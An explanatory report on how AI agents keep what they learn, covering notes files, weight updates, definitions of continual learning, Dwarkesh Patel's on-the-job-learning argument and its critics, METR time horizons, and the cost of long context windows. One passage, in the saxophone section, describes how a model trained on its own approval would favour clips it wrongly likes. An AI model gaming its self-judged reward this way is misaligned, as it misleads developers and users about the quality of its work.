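# Memory, Continual Learning and Self-Judgment in AI Agents

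## What an AI agent keeps after a task ends

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, where it acts, sees the result and acts again. Agents write software, search files and run experiments, and one job can take hours and hundreds of steps. The job normally leaves the model unchanged, and whatever the agent worked out is lost unless a person or a program saves it. This is part of a wider problem that researchers call continual learning, which is how a system can keep improving from experience after its release without losing what it could already do.

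### Training, use and the agent loop

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for using them to predict which text comes next. The developer sets the weights in training, first by adjusting them bit by bit until the model predicts huge amounts of text well, and later by rewarding good answers and successful actions. After release, the weights normally stay fixed, however many conversations the model has. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes this split between training and deployment as common practice in deep learning.

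The model processes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account in one call, including both input and output. The model can learn from examples inside the window without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model that is given three invoices in a firm's house style will usually write the fourth in the same style.

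*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, describes the loop that the agent runs. A program around the model, often called the scaffold or harness, builds a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the program runs it, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool call.

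Codex does not rely on the server to keep earlier requests, so it sends the whole history with each new one. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens, it sends *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in all. For a hundred steps of 2,000 tokens each, it sends about 10 million tokens to produce a 200,000-token transcript. Caching avoids much of the repeated computation as long as the start of the prompt stays exactly the same. Even with caching, the agent at step 90 still relies on the resent text of step 3 for what happened in that step.

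The agent loses that text when the session ends. According to the Claude Code documentation page *How Claude remembers your project*, each session of Anthropic's coding agent begins with a fresh context window, and only files of instructions and notes carry knowledge from one session to the next.

### One fact and where to keep it

Suppose that on Monday a shop asks an agent to add a discount to its checkout page. The agent's first attempt shows a mug at $1,999. It finds that the database lists the price of this $19.99 mug as 1999, and concludes that the firm stores prices in cents, as many firms do to avoid rounding errors. It fixes the code, the tests pass and the session ends. On Tuesday somebody asks the agent for last quarter's revenue by product. The agent again needs to know that prices are in cents, so it matters where that fact was kept, if it was kept at all.

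An agent may keep nothing after a task ends. If it had learned that a database stores revenue in cents, the next time it will either rediscover this with a few tool calls or report revenue a hundred times too high. Keeping nothing takes no space, and nothing goes stale. But it works badly for facts that took an afternoon to establish, and worse for facts the agent has no reason to look for.

The fact is also in Monday's transcript, if the program saved it, and the user could reopen that conversation. But every call on Tuesday would then include 200,000 tokens, of which only about a dozen are needed. When the context window runs short of space, the program may use compaction, which replaces the full history with a summary, and the summary may omit the line about cents.

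Writing a note takes much less work. In Claude Code, the user can write the rule into an instruction file, or the agent can add it to its own notes. At the start of each session, the program automatically loads the instruction file and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's notes. The drawback is that they load even when prices don't come up. Anthropic advises keeping an instruction file under 200 lines, since longer files use more context and the agent follows them less well. It also warns that the agent may choose arbitrarily between conflicting rules.

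*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a blog post, calculates how long a larger allowance for notes would last. If an agent has a context window of a million tokens, needs half of it for each task, and writes 1,000 tokens of notes per task, ten tasks a day would fill the other half in 50 days. At that rate, 25 kilobytes (roughly 6,000 tokens) would fill in less than a day. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) eases the limit by searching a larger store and loading only the passages that match, but the agent then depends on the search to find the right notes.

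The weights are the remaining place inside the agent to keep a fact. Somebody would have to turn Monday's session into training examples, run the training, and check for catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's explainer, calls training in separate batches "expensive and slow". Tuesday's session would then use no tokens on the fact. But one set of weights usually serves many customers, and another firm may store its prices in dollars, so each firm would need its own copy of the weights or a small add-on module. Nobody can simply delete an outdated fact from the weights, either.

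The shop could also change the agent's environment instead of its memory. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, and that code remains after the session ends. If the agent renames the column to "price_cents" on Monday, or writes a tool that returns prices in dollars, Tuesday's session is very unlikely to get the unit wrong. But if the column is renamed, every other program that still expects the old name will have to be updated.

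### Two definitions of continual learning

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a six-post sequence on the forum LessWrong, broadly defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment. Such an agent learns effectively to the extent that the updates are constant, teach it useful things efficiently and do not erase existing abilities. The updates can be made to the weights, the context window, a memory bank of text or stored neural activations, the scaffold, or the tools. An agent that keeps a note like Monday's therefore qualifies, and the sequence lists the instruction files of coding agents among the early forms of continual learning. It also includes effective learning within a very long context, though as a weaker form than weight updates that persist indefinitely. Almost any agent that takes notes meets this definition, so the more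 interesting question is how well it learns.

Meinert and colleagues define continual learning more narrowly. They write about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting, and consider an agent that learns throughout one uninterrupted life. Nobody tells it where one task ends and the next begins, no reset undoes the effects of its actions, and it works within stated limits on storage, model size and computation. They write that reasoning with a frozen language model and a temporary context "is not itself continual learning" because it does not persistently update the system.

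Updates may go to parameters, memory or other internal state, as long as new evidence can keep influencing what the agent does later. The weights therefore need not change. Meinert and colleagues even allow for an agent that learns a general way of adapting and then runs on fixed parameters, provided that experience still changes something persistent. They treat their ten properties as aims, not requirements, and know of no published evaluation in which a single agent shows all ten.

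The two definitions treat temporary memory differently. A session that has grown to a million tokens partly counts under the LessWrong sequence's definition and doesn't count under Meinert and colleagues', though both leave room for notes. An older set of criteria is stricter about notes. *Continual Learning*, a workshop page from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, requires a fixed model capacity and no direct access to past experience beyond a limited amount. A complete saved transcript breaks the rule on access, and a notes file that only ever grows goes against the spirit of the rule on capacity. Those rules suit research on how one network can absorb a stream of data, but a company that can store its agent's logs has little reason to stop the agent from rereading them.

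Much recent work falls between the definitions. Dorovatas and Aljundi (2026) observe that most efforts to adapt agents extend the context window or build memory systems around a model assumed to be frozen. They think this approach has significant limits when used alone. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) is the closest to plain context. It concerns long prompts that contain a sequence of tasks, in which earlier tasks can help or interfere with later ones, although no parameters change and nothing is kept after the prompt ends.

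*CLaaS* (2026) describes a service that updates an agent's weights while the agent is in use, and compares it with an agent that only accumulates text. After each scenario, the program adds the feedback to the text agent's prompt. Past 20,000 tokens, it deletes the oldest entries first, so feedback outlasts the task but may later be lost. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), the weights stay frozen, and feedback from deployment changes a memory store instead.

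Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026), in *Continual Learning without Continual Training*, go furthest in avoiding weight updates. They train a network once to draw Bayesian inferences from a set of examples and then freeze it. When a new class of object arrives, they add examples of it to the set, which changes the network's inferences. The broad definition covers all of these systems, but the stricter one excludes the long prompt. Whether the stricter definition covers the others depends on how long the stored material keeps shaping behavior and within what limits.

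*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) avoids the dispute by defining continual learning as growing competence in a changing world. Its protocol lets a method change the weights, edit a prompt, write to a memory or do nothing between stages, and then measures what the system can do. This approach seems better. For most purposes, continual learning can mean lasting improvement from a sequence of experiences without losing earlier abilities, regardless of where the system stores the improvement.

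### Four tests of memory

Meinert and colleagues define storage as retained data and memory as the ability to preserve, retrieve, revise and release information so that past experience guides behavior. A disk full of transcripts, for example, is storage. Four tests help determine whether an agent also has memory, and they apply equally to text and weights.

The information has to last beyond the session that produced it, for as long as it matters. *Learning on the Job* measures this with "hold", the probability that an agent that passes a task on one trial passes it again on the next. It reports hold only when a changing memory store links the trials, because otherwise a second pass would show only how often the same model succeeds on a fresh attempt.

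The agent also has to find the information when it is relevant, without anyone pointing to it. Claude Code lets developers attach rules to particular folders, and those rules load only when the agent opens a matching file. If someone had filed the rule about cents under the checkout folder, it would not load for Tuesday's revenue report, which is stored elsewhere. The rule would still be on disk, but to an observer the agent would seem to have forgotten it. Meinert and colleagues describe the same confusion in reinforcement learning, where an agent may still have a skill but perform badly because it cannot tell when the skill applies.

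An agent also needs to correct what it has kept. Suppose the firm converts its database to dollars with decimals in March. The old note is now worse than no note, because an agent that follows it will report a hundredth of the true revenue. A good correction changes the outdated belief and leaves related beliefs unchanged. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests for both with four snapshots of Wikipedia, taken between November 2025 and February 2026. One set of questions covers facts that changed between snapshots, and another covers facts that stayed the same, which shows whether a method learned the new facts by damaging its other knowledge. The paper calls the failure to update "catastrophic memorizing".

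In an experiment that Meinert and colleagues recount, Wan and colleagues changed a reward in one part of an environment. Two agents that had learned models of the environment adapted poorly because their large store of past experience still reflected the old reward. But emptying the store made the agents forget what they had learned about places they had not revisited.

Finally, memory should improve performance on new cases as well as recall. An agent may remember that prices are stored in cents, but the firm also needs it to handle refunds, shipping fees and, one day, sales in Japan correctly. The yen has no smaller unit in everyday use, so a stored 1999 there would mean 1,999 yen. An agent will get this wrong if it retained only "divide by 100", but not if it understood that the database holds whole numbers of each currency's smallest unit.

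*Continual Learning Bench* covers six fields, from software engineering to forecasting disease outbreaks. Its tasks share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a code base or an opponent's strategy, which a system can discover only if it keeps information from one task to the next. The benchmark also reports a gain, the score with accumulated experience minus the score on the same tasks without it, because a strong model may do well on a later task without using anything it learned from earlier ones.

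None of the four tests checks whether the fact was right in the first place, which is why self-judgment, a model's assessment of its own output, belongs with memory. In Claude Code, the agent decides what to save based on whether the information would be useful in a future conversation. Training on past sessions also requires judgment, because someone or something has to pick out the sessions that went well. Suppose Monday's agent had checked only one row, which listed an espresso machine at 1999, and inferred that the price was in cents when the machine actually costs $1,999. Its note would last, be retrieved when needed and carry over to new cases, but every figure that depended on it would be wrong. On Monday, a test that compared the checkout total with the shelf price could have caught the mistake. A revenue report rarely comes with such a test, so the agent may have only its own sense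 of whether the total looks plausible.

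## The argument that agents are held back by not learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, made the best-known case for continual learning in a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools to rewrite transcripts, pick clips to post and help draft essays. He rated them five out of ten, which he found impressive. But they never got better at his particular work, so he still paid people to do it.

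Proponents argue that workers are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice, and that written instructions cannot pass on what practice teaches. They say a model picks up a user's preferences during a session but loses them when the session ends. They conclude that an agent can do many of a job's tasks and still be unable to fill the job. Critics have disputed each of these claims, and by late 2026 there was enough evidence to judge some of them.

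### Why workers become useful

Patel's editors became good by noticing small things, thinking about what the audience liked and changing how they worked. Nobody had to design a training exercise for each part of the job. Patel argues that this ability to learn on the job matters more than raw intelligence.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment under the essay that people often count the speed of learning on the job as part of intelligence. More importantly, Greenblatt argued that other weaknesses usually stop agents first. In mid-2025 agents could not match human software engineers who had three hours for a task, and Greenblatt thought they typically failed because they were confused or bad at acting as agents. If an engineer new to the firm could beat them in three hours, a lack of six months' experience there did not explain their failure. Greenblatt accepted that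 an inability to learn might well be what limited agents on Patel's podcasting tasks.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, rejected the comparison with employees altogether. Lambert likened AI developers to engineers who have given up on building a bird and want to get from the Wright brothers' airplane to a 737 as fast as they can. Models reason, though not as people do, and Lambert expected them to learn continually in their own way too. A firm would then not need a model that learns like an apprentice, as long as the whole system around the model adapts to the firm. This is a fair objection to Patel's picture of how a worker improves, but agents still need the knowledge a worker gains on the job. An editor who knows what the audience likes is more useful than one who doesn't, however they found out.

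Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, pointed out in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that training people takes a lot of time and money. Many employees cost more than they contribute for years, and an American doctor needs four years of medical school and then a residency before practicing alone. Hardly any firm has put that kind of effort into fitting a model to one job. A hundred hours of one person's tinkering is weak evidence of what such an effort would achieve.

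### The saxophone lesson

To show why instructions fall short, Patel imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one failed attempt. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student learns to play this way, however much the teacher improves the notes. Patel thought users were teaching language models the same way, since each session starts afresh with only written advice about earlier attempts.

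Mowshowitz doubts that the method would fail so completely. The notes could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, with far more material available on request. The student could build tools and hand parts of the job to helpers. The teacher could also send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as many times as necessary. Mowshowitz is confident that, with enough time and the right equipment, he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. The skill would then be stored in the program instead of the model, but it would still last, much as the renamed price column did in the shop's database.

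The analogy is weakest when the work itself is text. Playing the saxophone takes control of breath and fingers that nobody can fully put into words, whereas a fact like "this database stores prices in cents" can be written down in full. Patel made a similar exception for software engineering. Most office work falls between the two. A video editor can write down a rule to cut any pause longer than a second, but may find it much harder to write down when to break that rule.

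Lambert would give the model examples as well as rules. By one model's estimate, everything on Lambert's website came to about 500,000 tokens, which existing models could read in one go. Lambert had not tried this, and knew of no one who had gathered all the relevant context for their job in a form that a model could easily read. Lambert therefore called continual learning a systems problem that better tools for collecting and presenting context would solve, and guessed that by 2027 the result would feel like rapid adaptation.

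Reinforcement learning can also teach a skill, by rewarding successful attempts. Patel considered it too clumsy for this purpose because someone would have to build checkable exercises for every part of an editor's work. A smarter model might build its own exercises from a user's feedback, but that sounded very hard to him.

Greenblatt disagreed about how much this differs from the way people learn. He thought people on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly, either from a colleague's reaction or by looking at the result, and then adjust. A model could receive reinforcement learning on the same signals, with no special exercises. It would learn less than a person would, partly because models have lower sample efficiency (they improve less per example) and partly because they are worse at judging their own results in a way that stays reliable when training optimizes against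 it. For example, if a model picks clips and its own approval is the reward, training will favor whatever it approves of, including dull clips that it wrongly likes. Greenblatt saw both gaps as matters of degree and thought they were shrinking. For Patel's podcasting tasks, he expected simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning to be enough, though no product made this easy to do.

Greenblatt also doubted that AI has to learn as efficiently as the best human learners before it transforms research. Greenblatt put a human lifetime of computation at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, which is about 3,300 lifetimes. A system that learned as much as a person from the same computation would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt thought developers would more likely automate AI research before AI learned that efficiently,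 and would make up for inefficient learning with more data, more computation and practice environments.

### What a session leaves behind

Patel had noticed that models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result, its next suggestions could be good. By the end of the session, what it had learned about his style was gone. Compaction caused a similar loss in the middle of a job. Claude Code would often undo an improvement that it and Patel had worked hard to find, because the compaction summary left out why they had made it.

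Mowshowitz thought a user could fix most of this. Patel could start each session with a set of edited paragraphs. He could also record the reason for an optimization in a comment beside the code, where the agent would see it before deleting anything. Mowshowitz had not checked that such comments work, and somebody would have to realize in time that the reason will matter later.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes a routine based on the same idea, but doesn't test it with an experiment. After each task, the agent writes a few short notes that it will always load and longer documentation that it can look up. Each new model the developer releases inherits both. The post argues that this will be enough for most purposes, though notes only supply information, and greater intelligence has to wait for the next model. The hard part is writing the notes, because the agent has to work out what it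 knows that a fresh copy of the model would not, and predict how that copy will interpret them. The post suggests rewarding a model for how well fresh copies perform with its notes, on unrelated tasks as well as similar ones, so that the copies also learn when to ignore a note.

The real disagreement, then, is about how much of what a model has picked up by the fourth paragraph can survive in writing.

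### Forecasts for whole jobs

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had been much more optimistic on Patel's podcast. He had argued that even if AI progress stalled completely, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. In his view, more data would help agents with individual tasks, but they would still not build up the context an employee has.

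He also made two predictions that he would bet on at even odds. By 2028, AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including chasing people for missing invoices. By 2032, it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He gave the example of an AI video editor that after six months understood his channel as well as a human editor would. He expected the value of AI to jump suddenly then, because one model could combine what its copies had learned in every job.

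Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, commented under the essay that this later date was their only serious disagreement. His own date for even odds was the end of 2028. He argued that once AI could outdo human programmers, it would speed up AI research, and an invention that seemed likely to arrive in 2032 would come within the year. On this argument, agents could help invent on-the-job learning before they were capable of it themselves.

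### The restatement of June 2026

A year later, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel addressed a stronger counterargument. The leading developers were training models on millions of checkable tasks, hoping to produce a general problem solver that could learn whatever else it needed inside a long context window. If an employee takes six months to become productive, perhaps six months of experience would one day fit in the window. Patel called it an open question whether this training would carry over to everything else, and doubted that it would.

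Part of Patel's reasoning came from a puzzle about computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary websites and programs. Models had improved more slowly at this than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from a shop. Patel listed several causes, including a lack of training data and the number of tokens that video takes up. But he thought people had underrated another requirement, that a task should be "grindable" as well as easy to check. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code base and have them all attempt the same missing feature, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that tried to go through the same checkout on its site. Developers can build imitations of popular websites, and Patel expected computer use to improve quickly once AI could do that well. But nobody can build a thousand identical copies of an election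 campaign, a court case or a new business, each of which happens only once and may take years to produce a result.

Patel argued that such work requires a model to learn from scarce and messy experience, which developers were discarding. He estimated that 30 to 50% of a leading developer's computation goes into running models for users. A model could learn from that use what happens inside organizations and which mistakes it tends to make, but none of it improved the model. He compared the model to a brilliant graduate student who studies case after case but is never allowed to take an internship.

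Patel did not think longer context windows would solve this, because the stored representation of the context grows with every token. He also believed that people benefit from not remembering everything, since compressing experience helps them see general patterns. So in his view, the model had to store the lessons in its weights. But training needs far more examples than in-context learning does, and one worker's week supplies few of them. Companies had already shipped online learning, as in the Cursor code editor's suggestions, but it taught one narrow skill from many users' requests. Patel hoped newer methods would help, such as self-distillation, which trains a model to make the same predictions without a long context that it would make with one. He imagined that by the end of 2027, an agent might work alongside somebody for a week, get a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and keep what it had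 learned if the week had gone well.

The restatement improves on the saxophone analogy. It predicts that AI should quickly master work where attempts are easy to repeat and check, and it limits the need for learning on the job to other kinds of work.

### Long tasks and long familiarity

The most common measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. It times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to agents and fits a curve to the agents' results. The curve is *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *p* is the chance that an agent completes a task that takes a person time *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon. The constant *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a task a quarter as long as *h*.

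METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and that agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A horizon also averages over tasks that vary a lot. GPT-5, whose horizon is about two and a quarter hours, always completed around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

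In March 2025 the best public models had a time horizon of just under an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder checkable tasks, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human task times would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

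Twelve hours would still be four times as long as the three-hour tasks that Greenblatt saw agents failing at in 2025. Agents improved this much through better models, without learning on the job. So Greenblatt was right that, for software work that can be checked, something other than the inability to learn on the job was holding agents back.

Mathematics is an even clearer example of progress that didn't require models to update their weights on the job. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes how AI went from struggling with high school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

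Tasks like proving the Riemann hypothesis are very long but require almost no familiarity with a particular workplace. The problem and the relevant mathematics are published, and a program can check the proof. METR likewise designs its tasks to be self-contained and times contractors who are new to them, so it compares an agent's horizon with the work of a new hire or a freelancer. METR explains that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of the work of a professional who already knows the project.

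The shop's agent could face either kind of difficulty. Rebuilding the checkout page from a full specification with tests might take a person 27 hours, but an agent could do it with no prior knowledge of the shop. The owner might need only a minute to decide whether a regular customer should get a refund after the deadline, but would be relying on years of dealing with that customer and a sense of which past exceptions turned out to be mistakes. A longer time horizon would help the agent rebuild the page but would do little to help it decide on the refund.

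Evidence from inside AI companies lies between these cases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes the company's agents as research interns. They can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. In November, OpenAI looked at tasks its researchers had delegated to agents. Agents completed 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is a roughly even success rate on tasks about a ninth as long as METR's longest horizon. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents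 ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam finds an even larger gap at the stricter standard of 80% success. Naam estimates METR-style horizons for the companies' models from their general benchmark scores, and these estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. Naam discusses the objections that the benchmark index may be a poor basis for such estimates and that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. Even if the true gap is much smaller, a horizon on clean tasks is a bad guide to how much of a researcher's day an agent can take over.

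Real work also has vaguer goals and fewer automatic checks, and METR's tests of judgment suggest that the lack of familiarity Patel points to explains only part of the gap. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Knowing what METR needed would have helped with that task, but models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, which requires no knowledge of a particular workplace.

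Patel has changed his forecast but kept most of his diagnosis. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI research has many checkable measures of success, so he expects AI to become very good at it while still weak elsewhere, and then to discover what is missing. Kokotajlo had made much the same argument 17 months earlier, in a comment under Patel's essay. Kokotajlo's own dates have also moved closer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, forecasts that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

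In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 24, 2026), Patel repeated that the lack of basic learning abilities makes models less productive. GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, he said, but "it can't be my video editor". This is one employer's opinion, and he describes no trial, so it is much weaker evidence than a benchmark. But he had used the same job as his example in 2025, and models had since improved enormously at almost everything people measure.

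His claim about why workers are valuable still holds for jobs like that one, which depend on knowing particular people and their tastes. It doesn't hold for useful work in general, since agents now complete days' worth of it for people they have never worked with before. The claim that a session's lessons are lost is true only when nobody saves them. The conclusion that agents cannot yet fill many whole jobs still looks right, but it no longer supports the slow timeline that Patel first drew from it.

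The saxophone premise is the hardest to judge. METR's tasks and the mathematical problems don't test it, because they include everything a newcomer needs. A proper test would give one copy of an agent six months of a firm's records and notes, give another copy none, and compare their work on the same tasks with that of a person who had spent those six months at the firm.

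## Long context windows as memory

The simplest way to give an agent six months of a firm's records is to put all of them into its context window. Models already learn well from text in context, and nobody has to write notes or run training. Whether this can serve as memory depends on how much it costs to hold that much text in context and how well a model can use it.

### How a model uses earlier tokens

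Almost all language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. In every layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for the token, each of which is a list of numbers. Roughly, the query describes what earlier information would be useful, the key describes what information the token has for later tokens, and the value contains that information.

Next, in the attention step, the model multiplies the new token's query by each earlier token's key, number by number, and adds up the products. A better match gives a higher total. The model converts the totals into shares that add up to one, then adds up the tokens' values, weighted by those shares. If *q* is the query, *k*ᵢ is the key of token *i* and *d* is the length of the lists, then token *i* gets the share exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*). Suppose the shop's agent is writing code that refunds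 a customer. When it reaches the amount, its query may match the key of "cents" in a database printout from 150,000 tokens earlier. The value of "cents" then gets a large share, and the agent writes 1999 instead of 19.99.

Each token draws only on the tokens before it, so later text never changes its keys and values. The program that runs the model therefore stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step. Each new token adds keys and values in every layer. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each key or value is a list of 128 two-byte numbers, so each token takes up 80 × 16 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB.

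Computation also grows with the length of the context. For each new token, Llama 3 70B performs about 140 billion operations, roughly two per weight, however long the context is. Attention adds about 2.6 million operations for each earlier token. It matches the fixed amount at about 53,000 tokens, and at a million tokens, which is more than Llama 3 70B can read, it would take 19 times as much work as everything else. To read a text of *n* tokens from scratch, the model makes about *n*²/2 comparisons in each layer, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons.

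### Current windows

Leading models now take in about a million tokens, or 750,000 words. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that size for all four of its current models, from Fable 5.2 down to the inexpensive Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input. Google's *Long context* gives "1 million or more tokens" for many Gemini models, and a comparison by AI Toolbox (2026) also puts Gemini models at about a million.

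Windows of this size are not new. Google's *What is a long context window?* reports that the team behind Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, reached 10 million tokens in internal research. According to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, Google DeepMind did not release that version because it cost too much to run. Epoch AI also calculated that context lengths were growing 30-fold a year. The leading models have not kept to that trend, since Gemini 2.5 Pro already had a million-token window in 2025.

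### The price of six months at a desk

A model stores far more detail about the text in its context than about its training data. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* quantifies the difference for Llama 3 70B. The cache takes 320 KB, or about 2.6 million bits, per token. The weights take 1.12 trillion bits (70 billion parameters × 16 bits), and the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the weights hold about 0.075 bits per training token. The cache therefore uses about 35 million times as many bits per token as the weights.

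This helps explain why a model can quote a contract in its context exactly but misremember an article from its training data. However, the ratio compares storage space, not knowledge. Llama 3 chooses each token from about 128,000 possibilities, so a token carries at most 17 bits. The rest of the 2.6 million bits are intermediate results that the model can compute again from the text. Training data is also very repetitive, and much of it is not worth keeping.

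Epoch AI estimates that a recording of a computer screen fills a million tokens in about half an hour, at two images a second and 250 tokens per image. At that rate, recording someone's work for 40 hours a week over 26 weeks would produce about 2 billion tokens, and Llama 3 70B would need roughly 670 TB of cache to hold them. That is nearly 5,000 times the size of the model's weights, which take up 140 GB. To read the recording, the model would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations for attention alone, which is close to what Meta needed to train it.

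Text takes much less space. Epoch AI assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day, about three research papers, and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, which adds another 60,000. Rounded up to 100,000 tokens a day, that comes to 13 million tokens over 130 working days, or about 4.2 TB of cache. The estimate leaves out everything the person sees and hears, which may not matter much for an accountant but would be most of the job for Patel's video editor.

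Using the context would also cost money at every step. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists input tokens at $8 per million and cached tokens at $0.20 per million. If Anthropic sold a 13-million-token window at those rates, the first reading would cost $104 and each later call $2.60, so a task of a hundred steps would cost about $360. The screen recording would cost more than $16,000 to read and about $400 for each later call. Real prices might well be higher, since OpenAI charges double for GPT-6 Astra's input when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. A firm might pay $360 for a week's worth of programming, but it is unlikely to pay $100 to decide on one refund.

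### Smaller caches

Newer designs need less room than Llama 3. One method is to limit how far back most layers can attend. The online primer *Gemma 4* describes this method in Google DeepMind's open models of the same name. Some layers attend to the whole context of *n* tokens, while others attend only to a window of *w* nearby tokens, which reduces their computation from the order of *n*² to *n* × *w*. ApX's specifications for one Gemma 4 model list 30 layers, 25 of which attend only to the last 1,024 tokens.

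If the same proportion of its layers were limited, Llama 3 70B would add a sixth as much to its cache for each new token. The program could also compress the cache by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16.

| Cache design | Per token | Six months of screenshots | Six months of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B as released | 320 KB | 670 TB | 4.2 TB |
| Five-sixths of layers limited to 1,024 tokens | 53 KB | 110 TB | 690 GB |
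| The same, with 4-bit numbers | 13 KB | 28 TB | 170 GB |

The smallest text cache is not much larger than the model and would fit on a single server with several AI chips. But 4-bit numbers are less precise, and because most layers are limited, only a few can directly access anything from the first month.

Sparse attention also saves computation, by having the model attend only to a small set of earlier tokens that look relevant. The program usually still has to keep the whole cache, because any token might become relevant later. Other designs replace some attention layers with ones that keep a running state of fixed size. Their memory use never grows, but they have to blend or discard old information as new text comes in. Test-time training uses some of the model's weights as the running state. Epoch AI also mentions a learned cache, a compact set of keys and values that would replace a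 much longer record and might preserve know-how that a written summary loses.

Keeping six months of text in context is therefore expensive but within reach, although designs that keep an entry for every token can't hold six months of everything on a person's screen.

### Accuracy in long contexts

A model may also fail to use information in its context. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when that document came first or last. When it was in the middle of a long set, GPT-3.5-Turbo could do worse than with no documents.

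Models have since become very good at finding one fact. Google Cloud's *Long context* guide claims retrieval accuracy above 99%. Telling similar things apart is harder. A common test puts eight nearly identical requests into a long conversation and asks the model to repeat its answer to one of them, such as the fifth. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 reports that the best model listed scores 66.4% on this test at 128,000 tokens, and the others score 44.1% or lower. These are fairly small open models, and leading models may do much better.

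Combining many facts is harder still. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with transcripts of a guessing game. A program picks a secret Pokémon, and a simulated agent tries to identify it. After each wrong guess, the program compares the guess with the secret Pokémon, attribute by attribute. The agent can also search for Pokémon with particular attributes. Models read the transcripts, which run from 32,000 to 4 million tokens, and answer questions such as how often something occurred in the feedback or which Pokémon fits all the clues.

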